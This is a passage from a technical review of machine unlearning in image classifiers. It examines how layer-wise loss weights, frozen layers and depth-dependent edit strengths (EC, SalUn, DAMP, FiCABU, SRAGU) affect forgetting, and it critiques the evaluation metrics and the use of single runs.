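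*Unmerge* gives another example of features that changed in the wrong direction. It measures the distance between the forget and retain features in each network and compares it with the same distance in the retrained model. When the task was to forget five tree classes with a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on CIFAR-100, the original model's distance differed from the retrained model's by 67%. After random labelling the difference was more than 100%, so by this measure the method moved the features further from the target.

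A simple fix for H-Mean is to score CKA as 100 − |CKA − 86.19|. The retrained model's H-Mean then becomes a much more sensible 95.0. Among the five sets of layer weights, the rising weights still come first, at 83.6, while uniform weights move up to third and inverted weights fall to last, at 78.1. The rising weights' lead therefore doesn't depend on Lee and colleagues' questionable rule, which favors inverted weights more than any other setting.

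The same correction weakens EC's standing against contrastive unlearning, whose CKA of 69.52 is much closer to the retrained model's and whose H-Mean rises from 70.7 to 84.5. Contrastive unlearning would then narrowly beat EC with any of the five sets of layer weights, even though its IDI is far worse than that of EC with default weights. The measured benefit of applying losses at several depths therefore depends heavily on how the evaluation treats CKA, but the ranking of rising and inverted weights does not.

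Distance from 86.19 is only a stopgap measure, because two networks can have the same CKA with the original model and still organise their features quite differently. Kim and colleagues' direct comparison with the retrained model is the better test, but Lee and colleagues do not report it for any set of layer weights.

### Forgetting and retention coefficients

Lee and colleagues also kept the rising weights fixed and varied the coefficients on the forgetting loss ($\lambda_{CU}$) and the cross-entropy loss ($\lambda_{CE}$). The two coefficients add up to 3 in each run.

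| | $\lambda_{CU}=1.0$, $\lambda_{CE}=2.0$ | $\lambda_{CU}=1.5$, $\lambda_{CE}=1.5$ | $\lambda_{CU}=2.0$, $\lambda_{CE}=1.0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget accuracy (%) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Retain accuracy (%) | 73.67 | 72.63 | 69.61 |
| Test forget accuracy (%) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Test retain accuracy (%) | 74.00 | 73.84 | 71.97 |
| k-NN, Office-Home | 70.76 (7.57) | 76.83 (1.50) | 61.47 (16.86) |
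| k-NN, CUB | 47.24 (6.32) | 44.95 (4.03) | 44.32 (3.40) |
| k-NN, DomainNet-126 | 82.81 (0.30) | 80.88 (2.23) | 78.71 (4.40) |
| CKA with original | 53.84 | 38.68 | 53.45 |
| IDI (absolute) | 0.139 | 0.051 | 0.155 |
| H-Mean | 80.44 | 85.75 | 78.66 |

These changes lowered H-Mean by 5.3 and 7.1 points, while the largest drop from changing the layer weights was 4.4 points, for uniform weights. The published score therefore depends more on the balance between forgetting and retention than on how the loss is distributed across layers.

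Most of that difference comes from CKA. Without it, the drops are 1.6 and 4.2 points for the two new balances, and 2.7 to 5.2 points for the four alternative sets of layer weights. If CKA is scored by distance from the retrained model, the run with more weight on retention does better than the default, scoring 85.7 against 83.6.

The CKA results are puzzling because CKA increased by almost the same amount whether retention or forgetting was given more weight. More weight on retention should leave the features closer to the original model's, and it raised CKA from 38.68 to 53.84. Either the equal balance has a special property or CKA varies a good deal between runs. This 15-point change is larger than the 9.7-point range across the five sets of layer weights.

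The IDI results are easier to explain if the sign changes. Values of 0.139, 0.051 and −0.155 would mean that a stronger forgetting loss removes more information, eventually too much. This would fit the idea that the default is best because its IDI is close to zero, but the signs are missing.

### Stage 4's own loss

The rising and inverted weights both add up to 2.4, and the uniform and last-two-only weights both add up to 2.0. The steeper rising weights add up to 1.9. A smaller total can mean smaller training steps, depending on the optimiser, so comparisons are safest within the two pairs with equal totals.

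| | Average depth | H-Mean | IDI (absolute) | Retain accuracy (%) | CKA with original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted | 1.9 | 82.51 | 0.328 | 73.49 | 33.49 |
| Rising | 3.1 | 85.75 | 0.051 | 72.63 | 38.68 |
| Uniform | 2.5 | 81.40 | 0.222 | 71.03 | 43.20 |
| Last two only | 3.5 | 83.74 | 0.100 | 69.66 | 35.73 |

In both pairs, the weights that favor deeper layers have a higher H-Mean and an IDI closer to zero, but they reduce retain accuracy by about a point. CKA moves in opposite directions in the two pairs. The agreement on H-Mean and IDI is probably the experiment's best support for favoring deeper layers, apart from the large difference in IDI between rising and inverted weights.

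Even with equal totals, the settings differ in the weight on stage 4's own layer, which is 0.2 in the inverted setting, 0.5 in the uniform one and 1.0 in the other three. IDI falls as this weight increases. It is 0.328 at a weight of 0.2, 0.222 at 0.5, and between 0.051 and 0.100 at 1.0. The measured forgetting might therefore depend mainly on the strength of the loss at stage 4, and hardly at all on how the rest of the weight is divided among stages 1 to 3.

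If so, the comparison would provide little evidence about whether layer weights should increase with depth. Uniform weights of 1.0 would make the loss at stage 4 as strong as it is in the rising setting, and the model might forget equally well. Lee and colleagues did not test that setting, which would best distinguish the two explanations.

However, the strength of stage 4's loss cannot fully explain these results. Contrastive unlearning puts a coefficient of 1.0 on its single forgetting loss. With uniform weights, EC's forgetting loss at stage 4 has a coefficient of 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, yet EC's IDI is 0.222, compared with 0.403 for contrastive unlearning. Even inverted weights, with a coefficient of 0.3 at stage 4, do slightly better than contrastive unlearning. The losses at earlier stages seem to contribute something, since the two methods used the same learning rate, batch size and number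 of epochs. If EC used Adam, multiplying stage 4's only loss by a constant would have little direct effect on that stage's updates, so the pattern would need another explanation.

### Where the features were measured

Both feature scores come from stage 4. CKA uses the features just before the final classifier, and IDI uses the last three blocks. Rising weights also make the loss strongest at stage 4, while inverted weights make it strongest at stage 1. An evaluation based only on stage 4 is therefore likely to favour rising weights, even if inverted weights remove more from stages 1 to 3.

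The results don't show that inverted weights removed more from the early stages, since the auxiliary modules at those stages could have absorbed most of the loss. EC is meant to erase a class throughout the network, but the experiment cannot show which layer weights do that best. Jeon and colleagues plotted mutual information block by block for ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. Similar curves for EC with rising and inverted weights would show whether the choice of weights moves the forgetting from one depth to another or only changes the amount at the end.

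The k-NN tests don't help here because they also use the final features. In those tests, every setting left the network 4.0 to 8.4 points better at recognising birds than the retrained model, and all five beat the original model's 43.00%. This is a weak test of forgetting because the forget classes are random, but there is no sign that any choice of layer weights removed the features that tell birds apart.

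### One run per setting

Lee and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, so any estimate of random variation has to come from another study. Jeon and colleagues ran twelve unlearning methods five times each on ImageNet-1K with ResNet-50. The standard deviation was between 0.007 and 0.042 for IDI, depending on the method, at most 0.22 points for retain accuracy, and at most 0.13 points for test accuracy.

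If EC's IDI varied as much as the noisiest of those methods, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.06. Rising and inverted weights differ by 0.277, more than four times that, and rising and uniform weights differ by 0.171, almost three times that, so both differences are probably real. Rising weights differ from the two deeper settings by only 0.023 and 0.049, which could easily be noise. This estimate is rough because Jeon and colleagues forgot five classes rather than 100 and did not test EC.

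By the same standard, the inverted weights' 0.86-point advantage in retain accuracy over the rising weights is probably also real. The uniform and steeper rising runs have identical retain accuracies (71.03% on training images and 72.49% on test images), even though their k-NN, CKA and IDI results all differ.

No comparable figures exist for H-Mean. If five settings were equally good and their scores were normally distributed, the best and worst would differ by about 2.3 standard deviations on average. The observed difference of 4.35 points would then be typical if H-Mean had a run-to-run standard deviation of about 1.9 points. The variation in IDI and accuracy that Jeon and colleagues found is too small to produce that much, since a change of 0.042 in IDI moves H-Mean by only about 0.4 points. CKA or the k-NN scores would have to vary a lot, perhaps by nine points for CKA. The odd results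 for CKA and Office-Home make such large variation harder to dismiss.

Choosing the winner by H-Mean tends to inflate its score somewhat, because the highest of several noisy results is more likely than the others to have benefited from chance. Lee and colleagues selected EC's weights by H-Mean on this forget set, then reported the same run in their main comparison with other methods. They tuned the other methods by H-Mean too, so the practice isn't unfair to them, but 85.75 is probably slightly higher than a fresh run of EC would score. A second random draw of 100 classes, with the weights fixed in advance, would give a less biased estimate.

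### One network, one kind of forget set

Lee and colleagues tested uniform and inverted weights only on ResNet-50 with randomly chosen classes, then reused the winning rising weights on CIFAR-100, the bird-like classes and the transformer Swin-Tiny. EC had the best H-Mean in all of those experiments, so rising weights can work in other settings, but uniform or inverted weights might have done as well or better there.

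The random forget set is also fairly easy. Kim and colleagues measured a CKA of 88 between the original and retrained models when the forget classes were random, and they argue that this much overlap makes unlearning difficult to verify from the features. The bird-like classes are a harder test, and EC did worse on them. Better layer weights would be most useful for these classes, but uniform and inverted weights remain untested on them.

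Nobody appears to have published a replication of this comparison, or another test of how to weight forgetting losses by depth in image networks. The closest later experiments vary the strength of direct edits to the parameters. Hatami and colleagues found that varying the edit strength by layer brought forget accuracy to zero without the loss of retain accuracy that more aggressive settings caused. *Unmerge* compared edits to every layer with edits to the later layers only. Both results are relevant to where a network should change, but neither experiment uses a loss at intermediate stages, so they cannot confirm or overturn the ranking of EC's layer weights.

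## Restricting the update to early or late layers

Layer-wise loss weights shift the forgetting signal between stages of the network, but every stage can still change. Freezing some layers is a more direct test of where a network has to change to forget. Researchers have tried retraining only the last layers and updating only the earlier ones.

### Retraining only the last layers

In *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022) proposed two simple baselines that never use the forget set. One resets the last $k$ layers to random values and retrains them on the retain set. The other fine-tunes those layers on the retain set without resetting them. Both freeze the earlier layers, on the grounds that these hold generic features and take the most compute to train.

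For ordinary class unlearning, resetting and retraining a single layer seemed to be nearly enough. With a ResNet-20 and five CIFAR-10 classes, the original model recognised 98.0% of the forget images. Doing this to the last layer cut that to 9.6%, and doing it to the last ten layers cut it to 2.0%.

Goel and colleagues then built a harder test by swapping the labels of 2,000 cats and 2,000 dogs in CIFAR-10. They trained a 110-layer ResNet on the altered dataset and treated the 4,000 mislabelled images as the forget set. They did the same with 400 maples and oaks in CIFAR-100. The table shows how many images each network still confused between the two classes in the longest fine-tuning runs.

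| Network | CIFAR-10, mislabelled images | CIFAR-10, test images | CIFAR-100, mislabelled images | CIFAR-100, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3,016 | 927 | 395 | 70 |
| Last 10 layers fine-tuned | 1,226 | 335 | 325 | 57 |
| Last 50 layers fine-tuned | 569 | 229 | 86 | 36 |
| Retrained | 390 | 184 | 64 | 31 |

Fine-tuning 50 layers closed 93% of the gap to the retrained model on the mislabelled images in both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Fine-tuning ten layers closed 68% on CIFAR-10 and only 21% on CIFAR-100. Training the ten layers for longer did not make up the difference. On CIFAR-10, six epochs on 50 layers left 758 confused images, fewer than remained after 30 epochs on ten layers.

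The ten-layer version confused 31% of the mislabelled images but only 17% of the test images, while the retrained model confused 9 to 10% of each. Some of this confusion may arise because the frozen layers trained on swapped labels and never learned to tell cats from dogs. But that would affect both groups alike, so the extra errors on the mislabelled images look like memory of their particular wrong labels.

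How far back the update must reach also depends on how the original model was trained. When Goel and colleagues trained the original model with early stopping and an augmentation that mixes images, retraining 10 layers worked almost as well as retraining 50 layers of an ordinary model.

### Where an output loss sends its gradient

Habbati and colleagues tested whether the choice of parameters matters in SalUn, a widely used method. SalUn selects the half of a network's parameters with the largest forget gradients, freezes the rest, and trains on forget images with wrong labels and retain images with correct ones. The researchers compared this selection with a random half of the parameters, with no mask, and with a version that ranked parameters by their average squared gradient. All four versions used the same loss, learning rate and number of epochs.

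They made ResNet-18 forget one class at a time, for ten classes of CIFAR-10 and ten of CIFAR-100, with three random seeds each. They expected the masks to make no difference, but an ordinary test may find no significant difference simply because there is too little data. They therefore used equivalence tests, which check whether the data can rule out a difference larger than a set margin. The margin was 5 percentage points, a little above the variation between seeds on CIFAR-10.

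On CIFAR-10, forget accuracy fell to zero with SalUn, with the random mask and with no mask, but prototype recovery still identified 93.2%, 93.9% and 93.6% of the forget images, respectively. It identified 41.5% for the retrained model and 25.5% for an untrained network. The three versions were equivalent on this measure and on the linear probe. On CIFAR-100, they were also equivalent on the probe, but prototype recovery was too noisy to show whether they were equivalent, with results for some classes varying by 20 to 44 points between seeds.

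The masks also depended little on which class was being forgotten. SalUn's masks for two different forget classes overlapped by about 0.40 (parameters in both masks divided by parameters in either). The overlap with a mask computed from retain images was the same, and the overlap expected by chance is 0.33.

Habbati and colleagues attribute the equivalence to how the gradient is distributed across layers before masking. The table compares the share of the squared gradient in stage 3, stage 4 and the classifier with those layers' share of the parameters.

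| | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Forget loss | 92 | 81 |
| Wrong-label loss that SalUn minimises | 99 | 89 |
| Retain loss | 95 | 79 |
| Share of parameters | 94 | 94 |

An output loss therefore already makes most of its changes in the late layers, even without layer weights. This would probably hold under Adam as well, because Adam evens out step sizes and 94% of the parameters are in those layers. Most of the change in the features was also in stage 4, while the features in stages 1 to 3 stayed close to the original model's.

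However, the last row of the table casts doubt on the word "concentration". On CIFAR-10, the late layers' share of the forget gradient is about the same as their share of the parameters. On CIFAR-100, their share of the gradient is smaller than their share of the parameters, and an average parameter in the early layers has more than three times the squared gradient of one in the late layers. SalUn's masks show the same pattern on CIFAR-100, where they kept 80% of the parameters in stage 1 and 44% of those in stage 4. Only the wrong-label loss on CIFAR-10 has a gradient that is clearly more concentrated in the late layers than the parameters are.

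The retain gradient has the same pattern, so the pattern is not specific to forgetting and is weak evidence of where a network stores a class. Large gradients also don't reliably indicate where an update will work. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) found high gradient magnitudes in the final layers of language models, but unlearning worked poorly when only the last two layers could change.

### Forgetting with the late layers frozen

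To test their explanation, Habbati and colleagues froze stage 4 and the classifier and trained only the earlier layers, which hold 24.8% of the parameters. If forgetting depended on changing the late layers, this should have failed.

With stage 4 frozen, forget accuracy fell to between 0 and 4% in all 60 runs, and accuracy on the retain classes matched the retrained model's. Freezing a stage fixes its parameters, but the gradient still passes back through it, so training can change the earlier stages until they produce activations that stage 4 misclassifies. Unlearning took slightly longer than with SalUn, at a median of two to three epochs on CIFAR-100 compared with one.

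The silhouette score in the last column compares how close forget images are to each other in feature space with how close they are to the nearest other class. It is near 1 for a tight, isolated cluster and negative when the images are closer to another class than to each other.

| Network | Probe, CIFAR-10 (%) | Probe, CIFAR-100 (%) | Prototype recovery, CIFAR-10 (%) | Prototype recovery, CIFAR-100 (%) | Silhouette, CIFAR-10 |
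|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 94.3 | 67.9 | 0.66 |
| Early layers only | 96.8 | 92.2 | 92.1 | 59.0 | 0.56 |
| Early layers only, triple learning rate | 96.4 | 91.2 | 90.4 | 59.4 | 0.53 |
| SalUn | 98.0 | 92.5 | 93.2 | 25.5 | 0.62 |
| Retrained | 91.8 | 87.4 | 41.5 | 25.4 | −0.09 |

The linear probe could detect the forgotten class whichever layers were updated. On CIFAR-100, prototype recovery stayed near the original model's level when the late layers were frozen, but fell to the retrained model's level when they were trainable. Tripling the learning rate lowered retain accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 3 to 6 points but did not close this gap, so too small an update does not explain it.

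### Why the retrained model scores so high on the probe

The retrained model's 91.8% partly reflects what the probe itself learns from labelled examples, as with Gao and colleagues' probe. The probe needs only a direction that separates the class from the rest, so the class doesn't have to form a cluster.

Suppose the forget images have features (0, 1) and (10, 1), and another class has (0, 0) and (10, 0). Each forget image is ten times closer to an image of the other class than to the other forget image, so the silhouette is negative. A prototype built from the first forget image alone misclassifies the second, which lies 10 away from it and only 5.1 from the other class's mean at (5, 0). But a straight line halfway between the two rows separates the classes perfectly. The retrained model on CIFAR-10 seems similar, with a high probe score, a negative silhouette and fairly low prototype recovery.

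The amount recovered from a retrained model also varies with the class and the attack. Dehghani and colleagues used prototypes to recover between 2.9% (automobiles) and 17.8% (birds) of a forgotten CIFAR-10 class from retrained models. Their own attack, which doesn't use the original training data, recovered between 12.2% and 54.1%.

On the probe, SalUn and the early-only update each exceed the retrained model by only about 5 to 6 points. Part of this excess could come from training length, since Habbati and colleagues trained the original models for 182 epochs and the retrained ones for 40. The CIFAR-10 prototype results are much stronger evidence because the excess there is about 50 points for either placement.

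### Do late updates imitate retraining?

The placement test can be read as evidence for or against favouring deeper layers. The features came to resemble the retrained model's, on one measure, only when the late layers could change, but the class was still there afterwards. Habbati and colleagues take the sceptical view and warn that a late update can bring a geometric score to the retrained model's level while erasing nothing.

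Their own results suggest that the resemblance is superficial. With the first seed, prototype recovery for the CIFAR-100 class "tank" was similar after SalUn (17.1%) and for the retrained model (18.9%). But the unlearned network classified 70% of its tank images as telephones, which a network retrained without tanks seems very unlikely to do.

The telephone results suggest a problem with the experiment. Habbati and colleagues describe the wrong labels as random, but their table of errors suggests otherwise. In CIFAR-10, most forgotten aeroplanes were classified as automobiles, automobiles as birds, and birds as cats. The pattern follows the dataset's label order through all ten classes, wrapping around from trucks to aeroplanes. In CIFAR-100, without a mask, images from nine of the ten classes were mainly given the next label. They attribute these errors to the geometry of the features, but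 more likely the code gave every forget image the next label in the list.

If so, the loss favoured moving the whole class together, which would explain why the cluster survived. Truly random labels might have scattered it more. The broader conclusion probably doesn't depend on this, since Gao and colleagues' probe also recovered a CIFAR-10 class almost completely after random labelling.

The test also lacks a version that updates only the late layers. SalUn's mask includes many early parameters, so the comparison shows that freezing the late layers prevents the change in geometry, but not whether updating them alone would produce it. *Unmerge* partly fills this gap by editing only the classifier and the last 8 to 18 of ResNet-50's 53 convolutional layers. For a network trained from scratch on CIFAR-100, the best versions reduced the error in the distance between forget and retain features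 from 67% to about 10% of the retrained model's distance. For a network that started from ImageNet pre-training, the error was 22% before the edits and 25 to 32% after them.

Edits to late layers can bring the features closer to the retrained model's, but do not always, and a linear probe could still detect the forgotten class afterwards. In the same experiments, SalUn moved the features further from the retrained model's. SalUn therefore appears able to match retraining on prototype recovery while doing much worse on feature distance, although the two papers used different networks and forgot different numbers of classes.

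In *Unmerge*, the best layer to start editing from depended on how the directions to remove were chosen. Directions chosen to separate forget images from retain images worked best when the edits began late in stage 3. Editing just the last eight convolutional layers worked best for directions chosen only because forget images vary most along them, which overlap more with retain features.

The placement test uses a loss on the network's outputs, which is its main limit as evidence about layer weighting. The intermediate losses that Lee and colleagues use could keep driving updates after the outputs have changed. The test therefore provides no direct evidence about their comparison of rising, uniform and inverted weights. Running EC once with stage 4 frozen and once with stages 1 to 3 frozen would be much more informative.

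### Opposite depth schedules

A method can update a fraction of a layer's parameters instead of freezing the layer or updating all of it. In *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models Through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning*, Gogineni and Nadimi (2025) varied this fraction with depth in three existing methods and did not recommend the same direction of change with depth for all three.

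| Method | Early layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Label flipping (training on wrong labels) | Update more parameters | Update fewer |
| Loss maximisation (gradient ascent) | Update fewer | Update more |
| Amnesiac unlearning (subtracting recorded training updates) | Subtract about 10% of each update | Subtract about 50–60% |

For label flipping, they argue that early features tolerate wrong labels while late layers would learn distorted class boundaries. For loss maximisation, they argue that early features are shared and need protection. Each argument is plausible alone, but it is unclear why shared early features should need protection from loss maximisation and not from label flipping.

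Both schedules beat the full update on retain accuracy. Gogineni and Nadimi tested 12 combinations of dataset and network, including ResNets and vision transformers, and forget accuracy was at or near zero. Retain accuracy rose in all 12 for both methods, by an average of 3.0 points for label flipping and 3.9 for loss maximisation. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, it rose from 69.30% to 70.85% with more updating early, and from 66.47% to 71.02% with more updating late.

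If opposite schedules both help, the benefit may come from changing fewer parameters at a time rather than from which layers they are in. Separating these explanations would require reversing each schedule or spreading the same number of updates evenly across layers. Gogineni and Nadimi report neither test for these two methods.

Amnesiac unlearning gained far more. It records every training update and later subtracts those from batches that contained forget images. Subtracting them in full also removes what the network learned from the retain images in those batches, and it left the same ResNet-18 with 13.64% retain accuracy. The partial version reached 73.72%, about the same as retraining (73.61%).

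With this method, pruning that ignored depth did worse than the best layer-by-layer schedule, but it kept the largest updates, while that schedule kept a random selection. A layer-by-layer schedule that kept the largest updates also did worse than the one that kept a random selection, so the selection method could explain part of the difference.

These results are all accuracies. Gogineni and Nadimi did not probe the features, so their experiments show how to forget a class with less damage to the others, but not whether either schedule removes more information about the class from the features.

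## Setting each layer's strength from measurements

Lee and colleagues chose EC's four layer weights by hand. The alternative is to compute each layer's strength from a measurement of that layer. Such a rule can adapt to the network and the forget set. It can also test whether late layers matter more, because if they do, a rule with no built-in preference should still give them more strength. The published rules scale edits or updates, or select layers, rather than weighting losses at several depths, so they test EC's choice only indirectly. Several also build in a preference for late layers.

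### How DAMP removes a class

DAMP (Depth-Aware Modulation by Projection), the method of Hatami and colleagues, edits a trained classifier once, without gradient descent. They divide every network into five stages; in ResNet-18 these are the first convolution and the four groups of layers after it. At each stage, DAMP does three things:

1. It averages the stage's activations over the images of each class, which gives one mean per class.
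2. It splits the forget class's mean into a part that some combination of the retain means can reproduce and a remainder. The remainder, scaled to length one, is the forget direction.
3. It changes the parameters of the next layer so that this layer responds less to the forget direction.

If $R$ is the matrix whose columns are the retain means, $R^{\dagger}$ its pseudoinverse and $\mu_f$ the forget mean, the edit to the next layer's parameter matrix $W$ is

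$$d=\mu_f-RR^{\dagger}\mu_f,\qquad q=\frac{d}{\lVert d\rVert},\qquad W'=W\left(I-\alpha_l\,qq^\top\right),$$

where $\alpha_l$ is the strength at stage $l$. At $\alpha_l=1$ the layer ignores the forget direction completely. With several forget classes, DAMP removes all of their directions together.

Suppose the retain means are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and the forget mean is (0.6, 0.3, 0.2). The retain means can reproduce the first two coordinates, so the forget direction is (0, 0, 1). If one row of $W$ is (2, 1, 4), a strength of 0.5 changes it to (2, 1, 2) and a strength of 1 to (2, 1, 0). The row's output for the forget mean falls from 2.3 to 1.9 or 1.5, while its outputs for the retain means stay at 2 and 1. The edit never changes the outputs for the retain means, because the forget direction is perpendicular to all of them. However, the output for an individual retain image can still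 change, since the image may have a large third coordinate, and edits to earlier layers also change what later layers receive.

The classifier follows stage 5, so DAMP's strongest edit usually falls there. Hatami and colleagues point out that DAMP does not change the classifier's constants $b_c$, whereas several other methods greatly lower the forget class's constant. DAMP therefore can't hide a class by lowering its constant, but Gao and colleagues showed that changing the vectors $v_c$ can also hide a class.

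### What DAMP measures and what it assumes

The strength at stage $l$ of $L$ is

$$\alpha_l=\mathrm{clip}(2a_l-1,\,0,\,1)\times\frac{l}{L},$$

where $a_l$ is the accuracy of a linear probe that separates forget images from retain images at that stage, and "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. A probe that only guesses has an accuracy of 0.5, which gives a strength of zero. The table works through an example, then repeats it with the probe accuracies in the opposite order.

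| Stage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Probe factor | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Depth factor | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Strength | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Strength with accuracies reversed | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.20 |

Only the probe factor comes from the network. Alone, it would make stage 5's edit 4.5 times as strong as stage 1's, and the depth factor raises this to 22.5 times. In the reversed case, where the class is easiest to read at stage 1, stage 5 still gets the stronger edit. Stage 1 gets a stronger edit than stage 5 only if its probe factor is more than five times stage 5's.

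Hatami and colleagues call the rule parameter-free, which is true in that it has no number to tune. But the depth factor is an assumption, based on the same feature hierarchy that Lee and colleagues use. The fact that DAMP's strengths rise with depth is therefore not independent evidence that late layers need more editing. The probe also runs only on the original model, with no retrained model for comparison.

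### DAMP's results

DAMP reduced accuracy on the forget classes to zero in every setting. The table gives retain accuracy in percent, with the retrained model's in brackets. CNN-5 is a small network with five convolutional layers, ViT is a vision transformer, and Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes. In the runs with several forget classes, DAMP removed two classes from CIFAR-10 and 5% of the classes from the other datasets.

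| Network | Forget classes | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-5 | One | 90.33 (90.70) | 67.35 (67.86) | 50.38 (54.85) |
| CNN-5 | Several | 90.34 (92.94) | 67.42 (68.13) | 34.68 (54.69) |
| ResNet-18 | One | 86.20 (85.96) | 59.34 (59.05) | 52.80 (53.12) |
| ResNet-18 | Several | 83.92 (87.96) | 60.84 (59.55) | 52.12 (53.15) |
| ViT | One | 76.47 (76.88) | 48.02 (50.18) | 37.51 (37.57) |
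| ViT | Several | 80.16 (79.10) | 47.96 (46.80) | 37.40 (37.07) |

Most of these results are close to retraining, but accuracy is easy to match. Masking the forget classes' scores, which Hatami and colleagues also tested, changes no parameters, yet it had higher retain accuracy than DAMP in 17 of these 18 settings.

The 20-point loss for CNN-5 on Tiny ImageNet may come from having more retain classes than features. CNN-5's last stage produces 128 numbers per image, and this run had 190 retain classes. Combinations of the 190 retain means can normally reproduce any vector of 128 numbers, including the forget means, so DAMP has no true remainder to remove from the classifier. DAMP skips remainders shorter than $10^{-8}$, but rounding errors can be larger than that, and DAMP would then remove arbitrary directions. Hatami and colleagues do not discuss this explanation, but it fits the pattern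 in the table, since the same network did well with CIFAR-100's 95 retain classes, and ResNet-18, with 512 features, did well on Tiny ImageNet.

The evidence about features comes mainly from CNN-5 on CIFAR-10. After the models had forgotten the frog class, Hatami and colleagues compared the similarities between images at the last stage, and DAMP's pattern was closer to the retrained model's than the other methods' patterns were. They also trained probes at each layer and subtracted the drop in retain accuracy from the drop in forget-class separability. DAMP again came closer to retraining. These results are encouraging, and the edit to the classifier cannot explain them because it comes after the features, but they don't show that the depth factor was necessary.

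### Does the depth ramp help?

The closest thing to a test is a sweep by Hatami and colleagues, which compared their layer-by-layer rule with nine single values of $\alpha$, from 0 to 1.5, on CNN-5 and ResNet-18 with frogs as the forget class. They appear to have used each value at every layer, so the sweep includes uniform strengths. At low values the models still recognised many frogs, and high values reduced retain accuracy. The layer-by-layer rule avoided both problems.

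The differences in retain accuracy are small, at most about 3 points for CNN-5 and 1.6 points for ResNet-18, and they come from one forget class and a fixed random seed. Hatami and colleagues did not test a reversed ramp, the probe factor alone or the depth factor alone, so the advantage over uniform strengths could come from the probes alone.

For the vision transformer on Tiny ImageNet, Hatami and colleagues added 3.0 to every $\alpha$. In the example above, this would turn strengths of 0.04 to 0.90 into strengths of 3.04 to 3.90. A strength of 1 is full projection, which removes the layer's response to the forget direction, and higher strengths reverse that response. At 3.90, the reversed response is 2.9 times as strong as the original.

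The deepest edit is now only 1.28 times as strong as the shallowest, down from 22.5 times, though Hatami and colleagues maintain that the layer-wise scaling is preserved because early layers still get smaller edits. All the strengths fall between 3 and 4 whatever the probe results, so the ratio can never exceed 1.33. These nearly uniform strengths still gave zero forget accuracy and a retain accuracy within half a point of retraining, so, judged by its outputs, this network did not need strengths that rise steeply with depth.

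### Weaker edits to early layers

*FiCABU* (Cho, Choi and colleagues, 2025) also combines a measurement with an assumed preference for late layers. It builds on selective synaptic dampening (SSD), which shrinks the parameters that matter much more to the forget set than to the training data as a whole, measuring importance by average squared gradient. FiCABU multiplies SSD's selection threshold and dampening coefficient by a factor that rises from 1 at the last layer to 10 at the first, which makes the edits weaker in earlier layers. The layers where SSD selected the most parameters determine the midpoint of this rise, but its direction and the maximum of 10 are assumptions.

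The gains over ordinary SSD were small. On CIFAR-20, which groups CIFAR-100's images into 20 broader classes, average retain accuracy rose from 92.28% to 92.58% for ResNet-18 and from 91.22% to 91.61% for a vision transformer. The transformer's forget accuracy also rose, from 1.26% to 2.67%. Because the factor never falls below 1, FiCABU can only weaken SSD's edits, so it may protect the retain classes simply by editing less. Weakening SSD equally at every depth or reversing the curve would test this, but Cho and colleagues report neither experiment.

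Their second technique worked better. It edits the classifier first, then works backwards through the earlier layers, and stops once forget accuracy reaches the level of a random guess. On ResNet-18, retain accuracy was 93.07%, and the method needed an eighth of SSD's computation. On a face-recognition dataset it needed only 0.00137% of SSD's computation, so it must have stopped after editing little more than the classifier. However, the stopping rule checks only the model's outputs.

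SSD's measurements can also favour some layers merely because their gradients are naturally larger. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) describes a variant that divides each parameter's score by the highest score in its layer. This removes the advantage without adding a preference for depth.

### A spectral rule that favours the middle

SRAGU, the method of Partohaghighi and colleagues, uses the statistics of each layer's parameters. It takes the largest tenth of the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$ (up to scale) and fits their distribution to a power law, $\lambda^{-\xi}$. Partohaghighi and colleagues regard an exponent $\xi$ between 2 and 4 as a sign of a stable layer, a lower one as a sign of too little training and a higher one as a sign of overfitting. The layer's strength is

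$$\nu_l=\sigma\big(2(4-\xi_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(2(\xi_l-2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

which is highest at $\xi=3$. SRAGU multiplies this by each parameter's average squared gradient on the forget set. The formula has no term for depth, but in ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 the exponent rose from layer to layer, so the middle layers got the largest updates.

| Part of the network | Exponent | Reported strength | Strength from the formula | Share of total change (%) | Share without the spectral rule (%) |
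|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 1.70 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 5 | 12 |
| Stage 2, first block | 3.40 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 16 | 11 |
| Stage 4, first block | 4.35 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 7 | 11 |
| Stage 4, last block, and classifier | 4.80 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 6 | 11 |

The strengths reported for SRAGU do not follow from its published formula, which cannot give a value above 0.78. The formula should give the end of the network even less strength than the first convolution. In both cases, SRAGU weakens updates to the late layers that DAMP and FiCABU edit most.

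Partohaghighi and colleagues did test this rule separately. The largest difference between the unlearned and retrained models' predicted probabilities for any forget image was 0.170 without the rule and 0.032 with it. Reducing updates only in layers with low exponents, which are mostly early, gave 0.092, and reducing them only in layers with high exponents, which are mostly late, gave 0.065. Retain accuracy hardly changed. Taken at face value, smaller updates to late layers helped more than smaller updates to early ones, which counts against a rising schedule. They did not test a fixed schedule that favours the middle layers, which might have done as well.

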